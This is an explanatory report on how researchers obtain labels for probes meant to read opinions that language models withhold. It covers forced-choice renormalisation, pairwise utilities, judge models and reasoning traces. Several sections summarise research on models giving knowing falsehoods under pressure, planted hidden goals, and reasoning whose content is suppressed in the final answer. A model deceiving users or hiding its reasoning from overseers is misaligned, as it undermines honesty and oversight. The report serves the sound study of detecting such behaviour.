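# Where the labels come from when probes are trained to read opinions that language models withhold

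## Withheld opinions and why a probe needs labels for them

A withheld opinion is a lean that a language model would show under some conditions but does not state in its ordinary answer. For example, opinion surveys often ask people whether they favour or oppose the death penalty for a person convicted of murder. Suppose someone asks this of ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant built on a large language model. The assistant replies that people disagree deeply about capital punishment and gives the main arguments on each side, but no opinion of its own. The same model might pick "oppose" nine times out of ten if the questioner allowed only two one-word answers.

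Researchers can look for such a lean inside the model as well as in its replies. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that learns from examples to predict some property from those numbers. To build a probe that tells French from English, a researcher collects sentences, labels each with its language, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. To build one for opinions, the researcher needs a list of questions labeled with the model's opinion on each. When the model hedges, as it does on the death penalty question, its replies don't provide that label. The researcher has to get it from another source, and that source largely determines what the probe measures.

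### Why the assistant does not say

Developers train these systems in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which learns only to continue text and has not learned to refuse anything. Given the death-penalty question, it may continue with a respondent's answer, the survey's next question, or a paragraph from a newspaper. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests but usually declines some of them, either by refusing to answer or by hedging, which means surveying several views without committing to any. Hedges are more likely to mislead someone collecting labels, because a careless reader can find a lean in the text (two more sentences for abolition than for retention, say) that may reflect only how people usually write about the subject.

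The companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announces its current edition. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style in this edition but kept objectivity as one of the firmer standards. Users and developers may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request merely from what it thinks the person would like to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an example from the new text in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives what supporters and critics say about the decision, while the bad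 one summarizes it in a partisan way.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which counts a model expressing personal opinions as one form of bias. An assistant would score worse on that measure for taking either side on the death penalty. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), OpenAI says its goal is to help users explore several perspectives on contested topics rather than give them a single answer.

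Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. The blogger Szczesny quotes the document as calling for "professional reticence" about Claude's own opinions on hot-button issues. In its guidance on political even-handedness, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic says that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect users' independence or help them form their own judgements. The constitution's call for reticence seems broader than this guidance, since it would also cover opinions that users ask for, such as what Claude thinks of the death penalty.

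These rules all govern what the model puts in its reply. None of the passages above calls for the developer to remove a lean from the model's internal workings. A phrase like "its own personal opinions" even implies that the model may have some, though the wording is weak evidence about the model itself. The OpenAI rule is also a default that an explicit request can change, which is why so many researchers try to elicit opinions by rewriting the prompt.

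The rules also describe how the models are meant to behave. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says the same of Claude and its constitution. So an assistant will hedge on one contested question and answer the next. A researcher who keeps only the questions it answered has a skewed sample of its opinions even before training a probe.

### From activations to a probe

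A language model turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of d numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector twice, once with information the attention mechanism gathers from other tokens and once with the output of a small network applied to the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states, and a researcher can save them at any layer without changing the model's weights.

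Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used the procedure in a clean form. They gave three instruction-tuned models the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person, and saved the activations at the last token. Separately they asked the same models for figures that such models tend to refuse to give, a country's average IQ for example, with prompts that get round the refusal. The numbers that came back served as labels. For each layer they then fitted a probe by ridge regression:

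w = (A'A + λI)^(-1) A'y

Here A is a table with n rows, one per item (a country or a survey question), and d columns, one per coordinate of the activations. A' is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The vector y holds the n labels. I is the d-by-d identity matrix, with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how heavily the method penalises large weights. The result, w, holds d weights. For a new item with activations a, the probe multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the products to get its output, a'w.

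The formula above gives the w that minimizes ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², the squared error on the labels plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives (A'A + λI)w = A'y, and solving for w gives the formula. The penalty matters because d, the number of coordinates, is in the thousands in current models, while n, the number of labeled items, is often a few hundred. When λ is zero and there are fewer items than coordinates, infinitely many choices of w fit the labels equally well.

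Everything to the left of y in the formula depends on the activations and on λ alone. Call it M, so that w = My. Now suppose that each label is the model's lean o plus some other quantity s that crept in with the method of labelling, so y = o + s. Then

w = Mo + Ms

and the probe is the sum of two probes: the one the researcher wanted, and one that predicts s. Nothing in the fitting procedure can tell them apart, since it only ever receives the total.

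This holds exactly at a fixed λ. Shrivastava and Holtzman, like most people who fit ridge probes, chose λ by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out labels. λ then depends on the labels too, so the two parts add up exactly only after its value is chosen. Many other probes are logistic regressions, which predict a category instead of a number, and their weights are not linear in the labels. The contamination also occurs in those probes, but it has no formula as simple as this one.

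The label error s is harmless if it is random and unrelated to anything in the activations, because Ms then shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds items. If the activations also carry s, Ms does not shrink to zero, and adding more labels with the same slant only gives a more precise estimate of that slant.

### A probe with two coordinates

Suppose the activations had only two coordinates. The first, o, is the model's lean, which is +1 if the model leans towards the proposal in the question and −1 if it leans against. The second, c, is contentiousness, which is +1 if people strongly disagree about the subject and −1 if they do not. Four training questions cover the four combinations, and λ is 0.

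| Question | Lean o | Contentiousness c | Label y = o | Label y = o + 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Because the two columns of activations are uncorrelated here, A'A is 4 times the identity, and w is A'y divided by 4. With the clean labels y = o, the first weight is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 and the second is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. So w = (1, 0), and the probe's output depends only on the lean.

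If the labels instead come from a prompt that makes the model slightly more likely to say "favour" when the subject is heated, they become o + 0.5c. The first weight is still (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 1, but the second is (1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 0.5, so the probe is w = (1, 0.5). If the model has no lean on the death penalty (o = 0) and the subject is maximally contentious (c = 1), the probe gives +0.5, and the researcher wrongly reports that the model mildly favours the death penalty.

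The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The contaminated probe reproduces its own labels perfectly, gets the sign of the lean right on all four training questions, and produces outputs that correlate with the true lean at about 0.89. Raising λ does not help. At λ = 4 the weights halve to (0.5, 0.25), but contentiousness still counts for half as much as lean. The error shows only on contentious questions where the lean is weak, which include some of the questions people want such a probe for.

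Among equally contentious questions, the contamination adds the same +0.5 to each, so their order stays correct. A researcher could still learn from this probe that the model views the death penalty more favourably than, say, a ban on private schools. The researcher could not learn whether the model favours or opposes either policy, because that depends on whether the score is above or below zero before the 0.5 is added.

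Clean labels alone are not enough, either. If the researcher had trained only on questions 1 and 4, lean and contentiousness would have risen and fallen together, and even with y = o the ridge solution would approach (0.5, 0.5) as λ goes to zero. The probe would again score the death-penalty question at +0.5. The formula depends on both the items and the labels, so a poor choice of either can cause the same error.

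### What "ground truth" would mean here

The toy example specified the true lean. For a real model, somebody has to supply the correct label for the death-penalty question. Machine-learning researchers call this the ground truth, and here the term can mean at least three different facts.

A withheld opinion can be the answer the model would give without pressure to hedge. Suppose we could remove whatever makes the assistant hedge, add nothing in its place, and ask the same question many times. If the assistant said "oppose" in 80 per cent of tries, that would be a fact about the instruction-tuned model's own behaviour. The experiment is hard to run because the pressure to hedge comes from training and is part of the model's weights.

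A model's opinion can also mean the view its training text suggests. A base model trained on text in which people argue about capital punishment might continue a neutral lead-in with "favour" 55 per cent of the time. That figure reflects the text and the lead-in. Later training may have left the tendency unchanged or reversed it.

Finally, it can mean what some human group thinks. If 60 per cent of adults in a country favour the death penalty, a researcher can label the question 0.6 and train a probe on that. The label then describes those adults. A probe may predict it very well, because a model trained on a lot of text about a country is likely to encode what its inhabitants think, whatever its own lean.

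These invented figures (80 per cent against, 55 and 60 per cent for) could all be correct at once, because they describe different things. A researcher goes wrong by training a probe on one of them and reporting the result as another. The first is the target for a withheld opinion, as defined above, and the other two are evidence about it only to the extent that they correlate with it. In the formula, a survey label is o plus whatever separates the model from the public, and the activations may well encode that difference.

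Shrivastava and Holtzman say that they neither have nor endorse any ground truth for quantities such as a country's average IQ, that many of these quantities are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably, and that they care only about which values the models give. Their labels therefore fit the first meaning. But a prompt that overcomes a refusal is itself a kind of pressure, so the labels are not quite what a model would answer without pressure.

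### When a model counts as believing something

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have faced a similar problem, because labelling a statement a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes. In *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, even if they are in fact true. They concede that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. For their own purposes they use three criteria, any one of which is enough.

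The first is contextual evidence, where the conversation so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a software tool that states it. The second is neutral elicitation, where the conversation contains pressure that the researchers expect, given the model's training, to make it assert the opposite. When the smallest possible change removes that pressure and leaves no competing incentive, the model asserts the statement with high probability. The third is training-instilled belief, where the model is known to predict some training corpus well and could not do so without having internalised that the statement is true.

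Labels for facts can come from the transcript alone. If a log file in the conversation shows that a test failed and the model reports that it passed, the report is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues built nearly all of their training data from cases like this, 163,016 transcripts in all, partly because the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking and can therefore be used for any model.

The death-penalty question fits badly under all three. No tool output can establish that one should favour capital punishment. A document in the conversation might contain an argument for it, but that is evidence of what the document's author thinks, and a model does not acquire a view just by reading it.

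Neutral elicitation comes closer, and it resembles the first meaning of ground truth. But its definition assumes that the pressure is in the conversation, where a researcher can delete it, and that it pushes the model to assert the opposite of what it believes. With a withheld opinion there is often nothing to delete, because the developer trained the model to hedge even when asked the bare question. Changes strong enough to overcome the hedge, such as telling the model to play a character or giving it a list of answers that leaves out "no opinion", tend to introduce incentives of their own. A hedge also asserts neither side, so by this definition it is not a falsehood about capital punishment. (A model that says "I have no view on this" has made a claim about itself, which could be false.) The method does work for some political topics, since the FAR.AI probes also flag lies that prominent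 open-weight models tell on politically sensitive topics when put under pressure.

The training criterion fails for a different reason, which is that low error on the corpus does not imply any opinion. To predict web text well, a model must be able to continue an abolitionist's essay and a prosecutor's speech equally convincingly, which requires knowing who argues what but not agreeing with either. A researcher could train a model on one-sided text until it had almost certainly absorbed the view, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models with a planted hidden goal. But the researcher would then know the opinion because they had planted it, and it is unclear how much this would reveal about opinions that nobody planted.

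### Whether there is one opinion to find

All of this assumes that the model already has a leaning on capital punishment, which it may not. Shrivastava and Holtzman treat it as well established that language models answer inconsistently when the prompt changes, and one of their own results also suggests this. They compared probes trained on activations from the innocuous sentence with probes trained on activations from the refusal-breaking prompt itself. For one of their two refusal-breaking prompts, which shows the model five worked examples before the real question, the probes trained on the prompt itself achieved a correlation more than 0.1 higher in nearly every case. They remark that the models may be generating an answer to suit the prompt, with no prior estimate behind it. If the death-penalty question works like that, the blank column has no single correct entry, because the model's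 answer depends on how the question is asked.

A probe needs labels that mean the same thing from one item to the next. A model's stable disposition to answer a question one way supplies such a label, even if the model has no beliefs in any rich sense. Suppose a researcher asks the death-penalty question in twenty neutral wordings, with "favour" listed first in half of them. A model that picks "oppose" in eighteen has a stable disposition. A model that picks it in eleven has none, or one too weak to use, so its label should be close to zero. A model that always picks the first option also has a stable disposition, but it concerns the order of the options rather than capital punishment.

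Some evidence suggests that these dispositions carry over from one form of question to another. Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked their models to compare items in pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They turned the results into a score for each item with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the outcomes of their matches. For occupations, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for both IQ and the percentage of women. These were examples chosen for display, and the comparisons also needed refusal-breaking prompts, so the two measurements are not fully independent. Still, if the models made up a new number for each prompt, there would be no obvious reason for those numbers to agree with the pairwise choices.

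I think the reply holds, at a price.

The disposition belongs to the model under a particular way of asking, and the model's part in it cannot always be separated from the question's. If the model reliably answers "oppose" to plain survey wordings and "favour" when the question opens with a description of a murder, it has two dispositions, and neither is more truly the opinion that the hedge conceals. A researcher can train a probe on either one, as long as the label records how the question was asked.

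## The model's own answers under neutral or forced conditions

To find out which side a model takes on the death penalty, a researcher can start with the model's own output. The model can write freely about the issue, and a second model, called a judge, then marks which side the text takes. In a forced choice, the prompt lists the permitted answers, and the researcher records which one the model picks or the probability it assigns to each. The researcher can also have the model choose between many pairs of policies, then fit a scale that accounts for the choices. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may contain a view that the answer leaves out.

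All four sources describe the instruction-tuned model's own behaviour, unlike a survey of the public. But each format also influences the label, often strongly enough to reverse it.

### Forced choice and renormalisation

Suppose the prompt asks about the death penalty and offers three answers: A for "favour", B for "oppose" and C for "prefer not to say". The model gives A a probability of 0.07, B 0.03 and C 0.90. To get a label, the researcher drops C and divides by what remains:

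P(favour, given A or B) = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03) = 0.7

When a model gives a refusal 90 per cent probability, the remaining 10 per cent can still be split 7 to 3 between two answers. Renormalisation removes the refusal and rescales the probabilities of the two answers so that they sum to one. This preserves the ratio between them but loses the information that they originally totalled only 10 per cent.

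| Question | Favour | Oppose | Refuse | Label after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.70 |

The probe receives the same label for all three questions. For question 2, that label is right only if the refused 90 per cent would also have split 7 to 3. If it would have split evenly, the true share is 0.07 + 0.45 = 0.52. Without any assumption about the refused answers, the share could be anything from 0.07 to 0.97. Refusals that affected both sides equally would leave the ratio unchanged, but training may well have suppressed one side's answers more than the other's, in which case the remaining 10 per cent overrepresents the side that was suppressed less.

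Someone who can see only the model's text, and not its probabilities, also has to estimate its leaning by sampling answers. A hundred attempts at question 2 give about ten usable answers, and an evenly divided model would produce seven or more "favour" answers out of ten about 17 per cent of the time.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, document an extreme case, though not one about opinions. They showed models a reading-comprehension question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Then they asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In 118 of 120 prompts, the most likely next token from the open-weight model Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model had begun to answer the quoted question. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about 1.4 × 10^-15. Renormalising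 still turned them into a forecast for every prompt. In a larger test on three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.)

They suggest adding up the probabilities of the listed options before renormalising. They call this sum option mass and treat a median below one half as a warning. In the death-penalty example, the two substantive answers have a combined probability of 0.10, which would fail this check.

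The ratio can still be informative when the option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also had Qwen3 models assess whether their own answers were true. On one set of questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10^-10, yet comparing the two separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.66. On another set, the AUC was 0.86. Guo and colleagues could measure this because they knew which answers were correct. A researcher asking about the death penalty has no answer key, so they can see that the option mass is low but can't tell whether the ratio is still informative.

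### First tokens and written answers

Reading a label from the first token assumes that the most likely letter matches the answer the model goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three Mistral models, all instruction-tuned. They asked each of 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, ten times, with the options in a new order each time. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy then matched the written answers to the options.

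The two methods disagreed on 66.2 per cent of answers from the smallest Llama 2 and on 13.3 per cent from the largest. Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 refused 51.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate among the six models, while the largest refused less than 10 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if the model picked the listed "Refused" option or declined in its own words. Stricter instructions to pick an option generally lowered the refusal rate.

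When a model's first token favours one option but its written response is a refusal, the mismatch is roughly what a withheld opinion should look like, so it is not obviously an error. The other mismatches, where the model did answer but chose a different option from the one its first token favoured, are a more serious problem. If the first token is a poor guide to the answers a model gives, there is little reason to trust it as a guide to the answers the model withholds.

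The letter can also depend on something irrelevant in the prompt. When the instructions included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the instructions simply told it to begin with a letter. A probe trained on those labels would partly learn which option was listed third.

These rates are out of date because they come from 2023 models, and even in that generation the larger models did better. The underlying problem has lasted longer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two versions of it. In misalignment, the reply starts with words that are not an option, such as "I believe". In misinterpretation, it starts with a valid letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C".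 Option mass would detect misalignment but not misinterpretation, where the letter A is the likely next token. The Qwen3 results from 2026 add a third version, in which the letter answers a different question.

Even a correctly read probability may not measure how strongly a model leans. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models personas and repeatedly asked them public-opinion questions. On more than half of the items, the same persona gave the same answer every time, and the model's internal probabilities concentrated on one option. This concentration grew with each stage of training after the base model. So 0.99 on "oppose" may reflect a slight lean that later training has amplified, and a 7 to 3 split like the one above may be unusual. To get graded labels, a researcher probably has to average over many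 wordings and option orders instead of trusting the probabilities from one prompt.

### Forced and free answers compared

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied how forcing a model to choose an option affects its answers. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that gave this test to language models, 10 had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

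Without a prompt that forced a choice, the ten models mostly declined to pick an answer. Four gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the most compliant model answered about three quarters. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not have an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. In 22 it argued for only one side, so a judge could still label some hedged replies as leaning one way.

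They then tried four prompts of increasing force, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model complied every time. The two GPT-4 models hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompts included threats. Which questions end up with labels therefore depends on the model and on how forceful the prompt is.

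Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and the Mistral model on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Finally, they removed the options and asked the same two models to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar that took a clear stance. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched human labels on 99 and 100 per cent of a 200-text sample. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the majority answer changed from "agree" in the multiple-choice format to "disagree" in free text, and no statement changed in the opposite direction.

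If the format only made the answers noisier, some statements should have moved from "disagree" to "agree". The one-way movement looks more like a constant push towards agreement in multiple choice, or towards disagreement in essays, and the data do not show which. In the notation of the previous section it belongs to s, the part of the label that is not the lean. A researcher can remove a constant push by asking about each proposal twice, in opposite directions. Suppose agreement runs from −1 to +1, and the model scores +0.6 on "the state should abolish the death penalty" and +0.2 on "the state should keep the death penalty". Then

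lean towards abolition = (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2

habit of agreeing = (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4

The first statement alone would have given a label three times too large. The subtraction works only if the habit is equally strong in both wordings, which a researcher has to check. An earlier study that Röttger and colleagues reviewed gives some reason to do so, because GPT-3.5 appeared substantially more centrist when the statements were negated.

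Researchers have kept using the forced format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices miss the richness of open-ended answers, but defends the Political Compass because earlier work found that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. The 2024 experiments partly support this defense. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the chart. The format may be good enough for describing a model's politics as a whole, but not for training a probe, which needs a separate label for each question, because the answers to individual questions are unstable.

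### Pairwise choices fitted to a scale

Collecting many more choices per item can make the labels more stable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote one-sentence descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models the descriptions in pairs, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only the replies "A" and "B". They also showed each pair in reverse order. A model that always picks A then scores one half on every pair, so it appears indifferent between the two states rather than appearing to prefer the one listed first.

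To turn the choices into one number per item, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 0.84. A fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices, and the means, called utilities, become the labels. (The Bradley-Terry scores that Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted to their comparisons follow the same idea with a logistic curve.)

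Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. So the forced choices match free-text answers to some extent, at least where a model has no reason to hedge.

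Next they trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the activations for that outcome alone. The probes' accuracy at the best layer rose with model size and approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Because the input contains one outcome and no list of options, option order cannot affect the activations the probe reads, which is an advantage over probes that read a multiple-choice prompt.

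The property the probe picks up is less certain, because any single property that orders the items will produce consistent choices. If a model preferred whichever sentence sounded more pleasant, its choices would contain no cycles and a probe could predict them well. Among 500 outcomes as varied as these, a probe could probably predict many of the choices just by separating good news from bad. Policies are a harder case. The researchers also fitted utilities to 150 American policy proposals, including one to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage the states to follow. Most of the models clustered together in the resulting political map, which agrees with earlier reports of a lean to the left.

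Utilities also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every mean changes none of the differences between them, and so none of the predicted choices. A high utility for abolition shows only that the model ranks it above most other proposals on the list, and it would be higher if the list were full of unpopular proposals. To test whether the model favours abolition, the researcher must also include the status quo. If abolition has a higher mean than "the federal death penalty stays in place", the model ranks abolition above the status quo.

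Pairwise choices can bring out preferences that the model denies. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves for how GPT-4o's utility rises with the number of lives saved in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny valuing one population above another when asked directly. The preference is therefore a withheld opinion under this report's definition, but a tentative one, because the exchange rate comes from fitted curves and the forced format may have created some of the preference being measured.

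### A judge model on politically sensitive answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the labels in one test of their lie-detecting probes by neutral elicitation, their criterion of asking again with the pressure removed. They ask each general-knowledge question ten times with no hint, keep it only if the model gives the same letter every time, and use that letter as the label. Then they add a line claiming that the answer key marks a different letter, and count a reply that switches to the hinted letter as a falsehood. This gave them between 197 and 601 usable questions per model.

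Their political test has no hint to delete, because models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects without being prompted to. The researchers put 90 open-ended questions on such subjects to five sizes of Qwen3.5 and to Kimi K3, and had a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the answers. The judge saw the question and the final answer, and returned a verdict (truthful, deceptive or refusal) and a deceptiveness score from 0 to 100. Answers scoring above 90 formed the deceptive class, those below 10 formed the honest class, and the rest went unused.

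Refusals also had to be excluded, because the judge's instructions give every refusal a score of 0, the same score as a fully truthful answer.

The judge compares an answer with what sources independent of the Chinese state widely report. It does not measure what the model believes, so a verdict of "deceptive" indicates a lie only if the model has learned the independent account. There is some evidence that it has, since the largest Qwen3.5 answered a question about Hong Kong's 2019 district elections differently on two attempts, and the judge scored one answer 85 and the other 8.

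The researchers trained the probes only on their transcripts of factual falsehoods and used the political answers only as a test. After each answer, they inserted the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply "Yes.", and recorded the probe's score. They then did the same with "No." and took the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything the subject matter adds equally to both.

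All four probe designs reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. A simpler baseline, the probability the model gave to "No" relative to "Yes", scored from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

These results are strong, but the test used easy cases. It left out the 81 to 92 per cent of each model's judged answers that fell in the middle, and the clearest cases are the easiest to tell apart. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could improve its score by telling topics apart. AUC also measures only the order of the scores. When the researchers fixed a cut-off in advance, using honest examples from the training collection, the simple linear probe flagged just 17 per cent of Kimi K3's deceptive answers, while two of the more elaborate designs flagged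 all of them. It would be similarly difficult to set an opinion probe's cut-off between "against" and "in favour".

The method also has no independent standard to check answers against when the question asks for an opinion. A judge can check a statement about Tiananmen Square against independent reporting, but it can only mark which way a text about the death penalty leans, as GPT-4 did with the essays.

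### The reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before the final answer, and some developers let users read it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, asked the model in Chinese to comment on each, and added 20 harmless topics as a baseline.

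Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 per cent), the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the final answer contained none. This never happened on the baseline topics. It was most common on topics involving the legal system, politics and history.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to. They gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. On topics about specific events, V3's answer contained words such as "fact", "transparency" and "policy" that R1's lacked. This part of the evidence is weaker because V3 has its own writing style. Words like "dimension" and "core" were also missing from many of R1's answers, which could be due to style as much as censorship.

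Reasoning is useful for labelling because a judge could read it and record which way the model leans, even if the model removes that lean from its final answer. A transcript from the FAR.AI tests shows this working on a factual question about prehistory. With no hint, the largest Qwen3.5 answered C ten times out of ten. When a hint pointed to D, its reasoning still included the point that textbooks often consider C the better description, but it then argued for D and did not give C as its final answer.

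But the DeepSeek audit counted words, and a passage can mention a protest without taking a view of it. Reasoning about capital punishment may contain only a reminder to stay balanced and the same two lists of arguments that appear in the reply, which leaves no lean to label. Training also shapes the reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that depending on it to be readable and faithful is fragile. Researchers who use the reasoning for labels should remove it from the conversation before saving activations, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for most of their models. Otherwise the probe can get the label from what the model has just written.

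### Questions that drop out

Most of these methods leave some questions without a label, and researchers usually drop those questions. This disproportionately removes the questions the probe is meant for, because models refuse most often on sensitive subjects.

The two-coordinate example from the previous section, with its lean o and contentiousness c, shows what can happen. Suppose the model answers only when it favours an uncontroversial proposal, (1, −1), or opposes a controversial one, (−1, 1). It refuses when it would have to endorse something controversial or reject something that nearly everyone accepts. The labels on the two answered questions are perfectly clean, +1 and −1. A probe with weights (w1, w2) fits them if

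w1 − w2 = 1

and the second question gives the same equation with the signs reversed. Infinitely many probes satisfy it, including the correct one, (1, 0). Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty chooses the one with the smallest weights, (0.5, −0.5).

The researcher then applies this probe to a question that the model refused, with o = 1 and c = 1. The model favours the proposal, but the probe returns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It also returns 0 for the other kind of refused question. The probe is perfectly accurate on questions like those the model answered, so the researcher would conclude that the probe works and that the model has no opinion on the subjects it refuses to discuss, even though the model has an opinion on every question.

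Survey statisticians often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to replies from the kinds of people who seldom reply. Similarly, each question the model answers can be weighted by one over its chance of being answered. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the time, repeated sampling will produce some answers, and the weights can help. They cannot help in the example, because the model never answers two of the four kinds of question.

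The refused questions still have activations, which a researcher can use without labels. A ridge probe's weights are a combination of the activations it trained on, so any part of a new question's activations that is perpendicular to all of the training items adds nothing to the score. The refused question (1, 1) is entirely perpendicular to them, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A researcher can measure the size of the perpendicular part for each refused question before interpreting its score. When it is large, a score of zero may mean only that the model never answered anything similar.

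## Labels from harmless questions, applied to contested ones

A researcher can avoid refusals by collecting labels only on questions that the model answers readily. For example, when asked whether "happy" or "sad" is more positive, the model picks "happy". A probe trained on many such answers learns how the activations for the word the model picks differ from those for the other word. The researcher then applies the probe to a pair the model declines to rank, such as two political ideologies.

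In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this on thirteen models, from GPT-J (6 billion parameters) to LLaMA-2 (70 billion). On their code page, they call the manuscript unpublished and warn that they will probably replace its datasets, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Labels from harmless questions are easy to collect without having to work around refusals. But none of them concerns politics, so the method assumes that a model represents the ideology it favours in the same way as the more pleasant of two words.

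### A probe for pairs of words

Tang and colleagues put each pair of words into a fixed prompt, which tells the model not to be prejudiced and asks which word is "more positive". They randomly swap the order of the words. At one layer they save the activations at the last token of each word, h_a and h_b, and fit

logit P(a preferred to b) = θ · (h_a − h_b)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and θ holds one weight per coordinate. Training looks for the θ that makes the observed preferences most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry ranking model again, except that each item's score now comes from its activations.

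Because θ · (h_a − h_b) equals θ · h_a − θ · h_b, the probe scores each word separately and then compares the scores. Training a linear probe on differences is therefore another way of learning a score for each item, so its results can't show that a model encodes preference only as a comparison between two replies. An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) drew that conclusion from probe results, and the current version corrects it.

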